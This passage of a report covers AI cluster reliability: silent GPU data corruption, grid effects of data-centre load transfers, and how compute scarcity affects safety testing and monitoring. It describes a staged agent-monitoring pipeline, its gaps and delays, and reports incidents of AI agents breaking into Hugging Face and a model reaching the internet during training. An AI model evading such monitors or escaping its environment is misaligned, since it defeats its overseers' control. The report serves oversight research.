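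In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a 10,000-GPU job would have one about every eight days, and a 100,000-GPU job one every 19 hours. The eight-day figure fits Google's estimate, cited in *LLM-PRISM* (2026), of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

The true rate could be higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of matrix multiplications and did not cover every type of calculation. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed faulty chips. A new cluster may therefore have more incidents than average, while a well-screened cluster may have fewer.

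Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so counts of interrupted jobs miss most of them. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption, which engineers traced to just seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

Testing chips before use catches only some defects. In ByteDance's tests, the vendor's diagnostics detected two of eight faulty machines. The faults in this sample were hard to detect because all eight machines had already passed strict screening. Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70 per cent elsewhere.

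Many defects cause errors only with particular calculations and input values. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by replaying the work that had exposed each fault. Some GPUs gave a wrong result on every replay, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million. In another case, engineers ran the same training job ten times from one checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in at least six runs, while others looked normal.

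The loss can also look normal while errors accumulate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on real defective nodes with training on a healthy one. The loss was nearly identical, but the models' parameters drifted steadily apart.

Small errors are the hardest to detect. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested its detector by inserting faults while training two models with about one billion parameters or fewer. The detector caught 71 per cent of faults in one model and 63 per cent in the other. Among faults that changed only ten values, it caught just over 40 per cent in each model.

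### Could silent errors change a model's behaviour?

Silent errors can change a model's parameters, sometimes with noticeable effects. Salpekar and colleagues mention that Meta detected some corruption through model evaluations. Other errors seem to make little practical difference. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, models from defective nodes disagreed with the healthy node's model no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently.

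That comparison is reassuring about ordinary answers, but less so about rare ones, such as a harmful response to an unusual request, because a different data order might change those too.

A safety test could also give a wrong result for an intact model if the chips running the test are defective. An error early in an answer can change one word and therefore everything that follows, which could make a safe model appear unsafe or an unsafe model appear safe. Repeating the test on different servers could reveal the problem, provided that the software gives identical results on healthy machines.

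These risks follow from how the hardware and models work, but none of these training studies measured whether silent corruption changes a model's refusals, honesty or score on a safety test. The closest experiment is in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), which used deliberate faults to study how errors damage the meaning of a medical language model's output. The model was already trained, so the experiment does not test how corruption during training affects safety. NVIDIA's conference talk *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training* calls the effect of such errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

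### Heat, power cycling and sustained load

Engineers have good reasons to expect hot, heavily loaded chips to fail sooner, but most evidence from working clusters shows only correlation.

One of the longest records of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose operators tracked more than 30,000 GPUs for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of them, including 3,093 that had uncorrectable memory errors, and uses the position of each GPU's cabinet as a stand-in for temperature. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) also says that neighbouring GPUs probably run at similar temperatures. However, it notes that the scheduler tends to give each job closely connected GPUs, which could also fail alike because their workloads are similar, so position alone cannot show whether heat or workload is responsible.

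*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) examined a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs and found that chip temperature and power readings shifted in the hours before some faults. These shifts may help operators replace a chip in time, but they don't establish that heat caused the fault, since the developing fault may have caused the heat. Lablup compared 751 measurements around ten GPU failures and found that no single measurement gave a consistent warning across all types of failure.

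Overheating rarely stopped Meta's 32,000-GPU job directly. Records list cooling systems or thermal parts as the cause of only three of the job's 678 interruptions. The records are not enough to determine whether long exposure to heat had weakened the memory that failed so often.

Comparisons between generations of chips are also hard to interpret. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as older A100s. But the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, so the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. The remaining difference could come from heat, memory design or something else.

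The evidence on sustained load is more suggestive. Zheng and colleagues found that only 25 per cent of ByteDance's silent-corruption cases appeared in tests before deployment, while 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that repeated intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of circuits until they make mistakes. But the sample was only 23 GPUs, and the study did not compare busy chips with idle ones of the same age. The defective chips also ran at normal temperatures and clock speeds, which is evidence against overheating as the immediate cause.

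Workload can trigger errors in a chip that is already defective. Lei and colleagues showed this by varying the size of the numbers multiplied on a faulty GPU, which made errors only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. This helps explain why *LLM-PRISM* warns that high utilisation can activate hidden defects. However, full load would shorten the life of healthy chips only if it created new defects rather than exposing existing ones.

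The main argument against power cycling is the warping that Gan and Ranganathan describe. Google's smoothing test measured temperatures, not failures, so it doesn't show how many chip failures smoothing would prevent.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning identical chips to different loads, temperatures and power cycles, then comparing their failures over a year or more. Even a modest effect would matter in a very large synchronous job. In the earlier example with a failure every 50 minutes, a 20 per cent higher failure rate would raise the share of time lost to saving checkpoints, repeating work and restarting from about 40 to 46 per cent.

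## What happens to the grid when data centres disconnect

A fault on the grid can make many data centres switch to their own power at the same moment. The sudden drop in demand affects everyone else on the grid, whereas a fault inside a cluster mostly harms the cluster's owner. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia cut demand on the grid by about 3,800 MW in this way, more than three and a half times the IT power of the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking.

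### From a voltage dip to a load transfer

When a power line short-circuits, a large current flows into the fault and the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Breakers at both ends of the line open, usually within a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Many faults are temporary, such as a branch brushing against a wire, so the breakers soon close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again for nearby customers until the breakers reopen.

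A server's power supply can keep it running for only a few hundredths of a second without input power. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) monitors the incoming voltage and switches the servers to batteries when the voltage falls too low. Some systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips and, after a set number within a set time, start the generators and stay on them. This switch from grid power to a site's own backup supply is called a load transfer.

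Owners have good reason to set this protection cautiously. The Sydney outage began when a brief voltage dip tripped the chillers. Switching to backup power uses little more than some diesel at a well-equipped site, because the servers keep running, but it puts the grid at risk.

Neighbouring sites often switch to backup power together because the same voltage dip reaches them all and their equipment has similar limits. Utility Dive cites Kenteel Engineering's warning that a single dip can cause thousands of megawatts of computing load to drop off the grid simultaneously. Grid operators want sites to stay connected during brief disturbances, which is known as riding through.

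### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

Power stations can't cut their output the instant demand disappears. For the first few seconds, the turbines push as hard as before against a smaller load, so the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The initial rate is

F × ΔP ÷ (2E)

where F is the grid's normal frequency, ΔP is the lost demand and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. If E is 1,000 GW-seconds (an assumed value), losing 3.8 GW makes the frequency rise at first by 60 × 3.8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.11 Hz per second. Automatic controls then reduce the generators' output and stop the rise. With a fifth of the stored energy, the frequency would rise five times as fast. Sudden losses are therefore a greater concern in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid.

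Voltage rises for a different reason, a surplus of reactive power. Lines and motors need reactive power to sustain their magnetic fields, but it flows back and forth without doing useful work. A local shortage lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it, so utilities install capacitors near large loads to supply it. A line's use of reactive power grows with the square of its current, so halving the current cuts that use by three quarters. When a large load disconnects, the capacitors keep supplying reactive power that the lines no longer absorb, and the voltage climbs. More data centres may then disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage, which raises it further.

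The possibility of a sudden loss of demand can restrict power flows even on a normal day. If demand vanishes in an area that exports power, the lines leading out of it must carry more. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has lowered the permitted flow on some lines to leave room for this increase. Generators behind those lines sometimes have to produce less as a result.

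### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, and the utility Dominion presented preliminary findings two weeks after the event. According to Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and the Dominion slides that accompany his, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve. The apparent cause was overheating from wrongly tightened bolts. Breakers cleared the fault within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, each time it recurred. Dominion's timeline runs as follows:

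- At 07:56:09, the line opened, closed again at once and reopened.
- At 07:56:25 and 07:56:30, breakers at its two ends closed and reopened.
- At 07:56:33, Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW.
- At 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, the breakers closed for the last time and then locked open.
- At 07:57:40, Dominion recorded a second loss of 1,099 MW.
- Between 07:57:40 and 07:59:55, three capacitor banks disconnected and two reactors, which absorb reactive power, connected.

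PJM and Dominion attribute the second loss to the high voltage that followed the first. The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but load fell by 3,869 MW, or 22 per cent, in Dominion's zone and by 3,779 MW across PJM, which PJM rounds to 3,800 MW.

The listed times are less certain than they look. PJM's records show its total load already down by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second loss. This discrepancy makes the order of events harder to establish, though meter delays may explain it.

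Dominion concluded that the data centres transferred to backup power while the breakers were repeatedly closing. That would fit equipment that counts voltage dips, since the timeline implies at least four dips before the first recorded loss. But the slides do not include the sites' protection settings, and Wharton says only that the sites' response to voltage was the likely cause.

Grid frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. The imbalance between PJM's supply and demand reached 3,928 MW. Operators brought it back within the permitted range in nine minutes, and the limit is 30. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

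PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but the 2026 load transfer was the largest it had seen. Similar events in Dominion's zone on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025 each removed about 1,500 MW. The 2026 transfer was about two and a half times as large, even though the breakers again only had to clear a fault on the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres were "too sensitive" to voltage and disconnected too early. He compared them with early wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances.

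The published findings do not break down the lost load by use, so they do not show that AI training was responsible. The losses came from two areas full of data centres of many kinds, through which Dominion says 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic passes. In Texas, ERCOT (2025) identified 24 sudden losses of more than 100 MW between November 2023 and May 2025 in areas with many large electronic loads, all of them cryptocurrency mines. Load transfers depend mainly on power equipment and its settings, so a training cluster could do the same. The power swings caused by training steps are a separate problem.

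### NERC's alert and the standards behind it

NERC had issued its highest level of alert on 4 May, eleven weeks before the Virginia event. An earlier survey had found that most utilities and grid operators lacked adequate procedures for what NERC calls computational loads, which include AI clusters, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks utilities and grid operators to take seven actions:

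1. Collect the information needed to model each site, including its backup settings and its use.
2. Study how much demand could disappear at once and what would follow.
3. Reassess a site when it grows, changes its electrical settings or takes on very different work.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid's side and help customers improve ride-through as far as their equipment allows.
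6. Install fault recorders.
7. Set up direct communication with sites so that operators can give them instructions in an emergency.

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. They did not have to take the seven actions, and the alert rules out penalties for failing to do so. Accounts that call the actions mandatory are wrong, though NERC encouraged the mistake by writing in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that utilities and grid operators "must implement" them.

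The alert went to utilities and grid operators, not to data centre companies, which NERC's standards did not cover. A utility can require ride-through in a new customer's connection agreement, but it has less influence over a site that is already running.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, objected to being singled out. In SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, its vice-president Aaron Tinjum asked NERC to treat industries alike and respect the technical limits of data centre equipment. ERCOT had already answered a similar complaint in Texas in its *NOGRR Comments* of 11 March 2026. It said the expected growth of data centres and cryptocurrency mines posed a risk that older industries did not pose at the same scale, and that rules for other large loads would follow.

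On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computational loads by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), turned NERC's voluntary timetable into a legal obligation. It also made it possible for data centre companies to become directly accountable under federal reliability law, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

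NERC's proposal passed its final industry ballot in October. It covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May, NERC had been considering a lower threshold of 20 MW at 60 kV. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

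NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and modelling data, so they would not by themselves prevent a repeat of the Virginia event. Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements only in 2027. PJM's proposal addresses the problem more directly, since it is intended to keep large computational loads connected during disturbances on transmission lines (PJM, 2026).

*Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) describes a draft NERC paper that recommends basing the later national rules on a rule already in force in Texas, adjusted for each region.

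### The ride-through rule in Texas

The Texas rule, known as NOGRR282, took effect on 1 August 2026. It covers both frequency and voltage. A site must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, a range that easily includes the peak in Virginia. For voltage, ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110% and up to 120% | 1 second |
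| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Each dip in Virginia lasted no more than 0.05 seconds, so a site that met this standard would have stayed connected no matter how far the voltage fell.

The rule still lets a site switch briefly to its batteries when the voltage falls below 80 per cent, but the site must draw at least 90 per cent of its earlier power from the grid again within half a second of the voltage recovering. The sites in Virginia took up to half an hour to return to the grid.

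ERCOT also bars a site from transferring to backup power merely because several permitted voltage dips have occurred close together. A site whose equipment cannot avoid doing so must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. The Virginia timeline implies at least six in 81 seconds, so even this weaker requirement would have covered the dips before the first recorded loss.

The rule offers less protection against a second wave of disconnections, which could occur if the first wave raises the voltage. Until 2028, a site may disconnect when the voltage stays above 108 per cent for five seconds, if that is necessary to protect sensitive equipment.

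A site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to investigate, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. ERCOT can order it to disconnect sooner if it poses an imminent risk. A larger gap is that sites operating by 14 November 2025 are exempt, as are some that had reached an advanced stage of planning, unless they later make major changes. *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that ERCOT may ask exempt sites that cannot meet the standard to reduce their power use at times.

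### Objections in Texas

Data centre companies objected to the cost, the speed and ERCOT's authority to impose the rule.

Their supporters said that redesigning sites would cost billions of dollars and take years, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. ERCOT replied that modern equipment could meet the limits and that it had consulted the industry on what was feasible. The exemption weakens the objection about cost, because many sites that would be expensive to rebuild do not have to comply, but those sites can still disconnect as before.

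The Data Center Coalition opposed rapid implementation in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) and asked for more engineering work with ERCOT first. It also asked for a later cut-off date, which would have exempted more sites, but the final rule kept 14 November 2025.

The coalition had a stronger case on cooling. Motors in pumps and chillers respond to low voltage differently from servers, which draw their power through electronics. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of 27 March record a request to apply the voltage rule only to computing equipment or to 70 per cent of a site's load. The final rule partly grants this request by letting cooling equipment disconnect when voltage falls below 35 per cent. A site that uses this allowance would have power for its servers but not for all of its cooling, as happened in Sydney.

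Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large power users, argued that the grid operator, ERCOT, could not impose standards on retail customers and proposed calling them "guidance". In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of 24 April, ERCOT pointed to its duty under state law to keep the network reliable. It had used the same authority to impose ride-through rules on wind, solar and battery plants. The state's utility commission approved the rule as binding in July.

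### Cutting demand in an emergency

An unplanned transfer is harmful because the drop in demand creates a surplus of power. During a shortage, the same drop can prevent a blackout. Curtailment, a reduction in power use ordered by a grid operator or public authority, gives the operator time to prepare and lets it choose how much load to remove.

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 for this purpose in June 2025. More than 200 people had died in the winter storm of 2021, when millions of homes lost power while industrial sites kept running. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that data centres seeking a grid connection after 31 December 2025 must install a switch that can cut their supply in an emergency. When she wrote, regulators were still deciding when and how to use it. It is unclear whether they have used it since.

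The Data Center Coalition warned that even a brief interruption could affect hospitals, banks and police forces that depend on its members' services. Clif Lange of the South Texas Electric Cooperative acknowledged that cutting power to industrial customers could cause harm, but said the state had to be able to shed load quickly. Large companies can move or postpone some work, including training runs that save checkpoints.

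During Winter Storm Fern, the US Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* allowed ERCOT to direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators from 24 to 27 January 2026. *Order No. 202-26-06* gave PJM similar authority from 26 to 31 January, and the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a third order for Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas.

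ERCOT and PJM could use this authority only as a last resort, just before or during an emergency severe enough to let them cut off ordinary customers. Generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres and similar services were exempt. Both operators had to notify the department within a day of any use. The orders gave them permission, but it is unclear whether any data centre ran its generators as a result.

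The evidence that PJM curtailed data centres under a later order is also ambiguous. DOE issued *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) after PJM requested it on 17 May. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* says that PJM had curtailed data centres under the May order, but supports this only by explaining what the order allowed.

How much computing a site loses under either measure depends on its on-site generation. Suppose a site draws 1,000 MW and has generators for 300 MW. Under an order to run the generators, it could take 300 MW less from the grid and keep every chip working. If Texas used the cut-off switch, the site would lose all 1,000 MW from the grid and could run only what 300 MW supports. With generators for the full load, it could keep computing in both cases until its fuel ran out, so cutting grid power to a cluster does not guarantee that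 it stops.

Running generators to protect the grid also pollutes the local air. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the January orders put reliability ahead of pollution rules and could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel fumes. The department required sites to follow environmental rules as far as the emergency allowed, and justified the orders as a way to prevent blackouts and save lives.

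PJM asked FERC in August to approve a more regular arrangement. In a shortage, new sites of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply would have to cut their use before PJM called on the customers it already pays to cut theirs. Tom's Hardware reports that PJM has no authority to cut off individual sites, so it would depend on utilities and state governments to carry out the reductions.

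## How full clusters affect monitoring, testing and repair

Curtailment takes computing away from a cluster at short notice, and some safety work needs computing just as suddenly. When every chip is in use, that work waits until another job ends or someone stops one. For example, a model's behavior may call for urgent new tests, and monitoring software has to review what AI agents (models that act through tools such as a code terminal) have just done. After an incident, investigators replay the recorded activity, and technicians take machines out of service to patch the flaw.

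OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes work of this kind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI could not have reserved chips in advance for the new tests it needed. It paused access, built those tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

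### Why waits grow so fast

Suppose one server handles jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. The probability that a new job finds n others ahead of it, counting the one in progress, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The average number ahead is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), and each takes one average job length to clear, so

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) job lengths

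The wait is 4 average job lengths at 80 per cent load and 19 at 95 per cent. If jobs last two hours on average, a test waits about 8 hours to start at 80 per cent load and about 38 hours at 95 per cent.

Waits in a real cluster can be much shorter or much longer. If all jobs had the same length, the waits would halve. If 100 servers shared one queue and each job needed only one server, the average wait at 95 per cent load would be about a tenth of a job length, because some server is nearly always about to finish. A test that needs many servers at once loses most of that advantage. If a single training run fills the cluster, it may last for weeks, and a test can start during that time only if the operator stops the run or has chips elsewhere.

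Spare chips also need spare power. If the switchboard above them has no headroom, starting a test means slowing something else.

### Letting urgent work go first

Operators can serve urgent jobs ahead of others that arrived earlier. In the table, urgent jobs take up 5 per cent of the server's time and have the same average length as the others. Waits are shown as multiples of that average length.

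| Rule | Urgent job's wait at 80% load | Urgent job's wait at 95% load |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 4 | 19 |
| Urgent jobs go first but never interrupt | 0.84 | 1 |
| Urgent jobs interrupt others (pre-emption) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary jobs wait only slightly longer, with their average wait at 95 per cent load rising from 19 to about 20 job lengths. With pre-emption, the urgent job's wait no longer depends on how full the server is, which greatly weakens the queueing argument.

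*PecSched* (2024) shows a similar effect in inference. Letting short requests interrupt long ones cut waits for the longest-waiting 1 per cent of short requests by 58 to 87 per cent compared with first come, first served. These waits were also 61 to 92 per cent shorter than under a scheme that reserved GPUs for short requests, because the reserved pool was too small.

Interrupting a large synchronous job wastes far more GPU time. Suppose an operator stops a run on 100,000 GPUs to borrow 1,000 of them for a two-hour test. The test uses 2,000 GPU-hours. If the run takes 10 minutes to restart, the interruption wastes nearly 17,000 GPU-hours, more than eight times as much. Fault-tolerant training would reduce the waste, since one group of chips could leave while the others continued after a short stall. Taking the chips from small jobs that can restart on their own wastes even less.

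Priority also helps only if operators give it to safety work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examined two clusters with 4,704 NVIDIA A100 chips in total. Evaluation jobs were short and small but waited longest, because the operators reserved most chips for pretraining and ran evaluations on the rest. Evaluations made up 92.9 per cent of jobs and used 0.8 per cent of the resources, so running them first would have slowed the training runs very little. These figures are for evaluations in general, not safety tests specifically.

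Power control can have the same bias. Meta's Dimmer slows large training runs last, so it would slow a safety test on a few servers before them unless someone gave the test a higher priority.

### Patching and repair

Spare machines let technicians patch a cluster without shutting it down. This helps most when many separate jobs share the hardware, and less when the cluster runs one synchronous job. Lablup's cluster, for example, had 60 training nodes and three spares. Technicians could patch the spares, swap them in for three training nodes, patch those and repeat, but they would need 20 rounds to cover all 60. If each round required a 10-minute restart, the job would lose 200 minutes, compared with 60 if technicians stopped it once and spent an hour patching every node together.

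Stopping for an hour to install an update takes less than 0.1 per cent of a 54-day run like Llama 3's, but on a cluster of 100,000 chips it loses 100,000 GPU-hours. The update may also introduce a fault, so a manager with a deadline has reasons to postpone it. Electrical maintenance depends more directly on spare capacity. An operator who uses the full capacity of both sides of a 2N power system must shut down some computers before technicians can service either side.

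### What monitoring costs

The clearest public estimate comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which says monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

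The 20 per cent is a share of the inference that the rule covers, not of all the company's computing. That is only part of the inference done for research, though Ethan Mollick, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, took the figure to apply to all of it. If monitored inference made up 30 per cent of a cluster's work, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total.

Even a modest amount of monitoring can greatly lengthen waits on a busy cluster. In the extreme case, a server runs only inference that must be monitored, and this keeps it busy 80 per cent of the time. Monitoring that adds 20 per cent to that work raises the load to 96 per cent and, if no jobs have priority, the average wait from 4 to 24 job lengths. A server already busy more than 83 per cent of the time can't keep up with both inference and monitoring, so the operator must add chips, run fewer agents or monitor less.

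OpenAI limits the expense by checking in stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out on 29 October:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
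3. An investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases and can run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

The steps that use the most compute therefore run on the fewest cases. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewing model checks training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without the probes screening them first. In August, OpenAI had described the probes as the first stage for monitored work generally, so the 20 per cent estimate may no longer be accurate.

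An operator short of chips could quietly turn down some of this design's settings, such as the 5 per cent sample or the frequency of reviews. Delays can also weaken monitoring. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. If each review took two minutes (an invented figure) and reviews queued at a single server, the average wait would be 8 minutes at 80 per cent load and 38 minutes at 95 per cent.

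Operators must also decide what agents do while their monitor is behind or out of service. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, also quoted on thezvi, asked whether people would accept a rule that stops agents whenever monitoring stops. Under such a rule, a shortage of monitoring chips would mean lost work, but without it the agents would keep working unmonitored.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring all customer tool use in GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring has a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's system card for the model. The company does not intend to pass monitoring costs on to customers, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI says new monitoring and security safeguards will add 20% compute overhead*, which summarizes a report in The Register. No comparable figure from another large laboratory appears to be public.

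### The pledge of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work, but the team lasted less than a year.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and the team never got close to 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI later said it had made the commitment to safety work in general, not to that team.

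According to a Fortune source cited by Quartz, OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of four years or 5 per cent a year for four years. The promise also referred to a fixed stock of computing, which becomes a smaller share of the total whenever the company adds chips.

The 2026 commitment is easier to check from inside the company because it ties monitoring to specific workloads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said the company shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he did not say how much.

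### Has scarce computing delayed safety work?

There seems to be no public account of a specific chip shortage delaying a safety test, weakening monitoring or postponing maintenance. The link is inferred, with support from cases that come close to showing it.

The refusals that Fortune reported are the closest evidence. They suggest that safety researchers lost out when chips were scarce, but the sources were unnamed, and the report does not identify a test that came too late. Teams inside laboratories do compete for chips. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut the allocation of a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, in favour of another project, but that dispute was not about safety.

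No monitor was watching the reasoning of OpenAI's agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the missed warnings to gaps in coverage and poor escalation, and does not mention a lack of chips. The computing power that monitoring requires may have influenced which workloads OpenAI covered, but nothing published shows that it did.

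In August, after the incident, many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A reserve of idle GPUs would not have shortened the wait, because a lack of chips did not cause it.

Later evidence suggests that monitoring can keep up on a large cluster. In September, an OpenAI model in training found a way onto the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a single case reported by OpenAI itself, and nobody outside the company knows how busy the cluster was.

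### The case against idle chips

Keeping 5 per cent of a 1 GW site idle would tie up $1.9 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of capital costs. The price of renting an H100 for a year rose by 60 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Hindustan Times article. Idle chips also slow research, since OpenAI describes computing as one of the limits on its progress.

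A simulation in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) shows that a crude reserve can leave much of a cluster idle. A scheduler received notice at 18:00 that a large training job would arrive at 22:00, and began to hold more than 1,200 nodes for it. The share of nodes with a job fell from 90 per cent to below 50 per cent. The scheduler reduced the waste by filling the reserved nodes with jobs that it predicted would finish before the large job arrived.

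*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how a laboratory should divide its chips among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. When finishing the more capable models would greatly improve customers' services, the laboratory should take chips for safety research from customers, because taking them from capability research would delay that improvement. When the improvement would be smaller, it should take chips from both. In the baseline, moving customers' chips to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. These results depend on how much each unit of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured.

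Idle machines can be a risk. An intruder, or an agent with stolen administrator rights, could start a job on unused chips without slowing anyone else's work, so no user would complain. But if a reserve is supposed to stay idle, an alarm for it is simple to design, because any activity there is suspicious.

The amount of computing needed to review an incident also weakens the case for a large idle reserve. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed the July incident independently. METR (2026) estimates that the review used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the models), which the group received free. If the capital cost of a site the size of New Carlisle is spread over five years, $400,000 would pay for 1 per cent of its capacity for about two days. OpenAI's own review covered millions of recorded runs and must have needed more computing, but the company gives no cost.

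For urgent tests and replays, an operator could get most of the benefit of idle chips at a fraction of the price by running a pool of interruptible jobs that safety work is always allowed to displace. The pool has to be as large as the biggest test anyone might need urgently. Monitoring, by contrast, needs more chips as the activity it covers grows, so an operator can plan for it by assigning chips to monitors whenever it assigns them to agents.

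### Measurements that would settle it

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload's GPU-hours, with monitoring as a separate category, and publish the totals. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. The totals would show whether a company kept a promise like the one made in 2023, but not how long an urgent test had to wait.

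To measure how full clusters affect safety testing, companies would have to record when staff requested each test, when it started, how many chips it needed, what priority it had and how full the cluster was. For monitoring, it would be useful to record the time from an agent's action to its review and the share of activity that no monitor reviewed. For maintenance, it would be useful to record the number of days from a patch's release to its installation and the reason for any delay.

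Spare chips add little if urgent tests start within minutes even at 98 per cent load. But if high-priority tests wait longer as load rises, the queueing argument holds in practice. Simply comparing busy and quiet weeks could mislead, because clusters are often busiest just before a release, when staff also request the most tests. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, ending on 1 October 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The pause has a similar flaw as a natural experiment, because engineers were repairing security at the same time. A company could get a cleaner answer by randomly varying the share of chips held in reserve each week, say among 0, 2 and 5 per cent, and comparing the delays.

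## What power and network data reveal about a cluster's work

Dean and Larsen's proposal to publish GPU-hours by category relies on companies to label their own work honestly. An auditor could check those labels against the traces a large job leaves in a building's power supply, chips and network.

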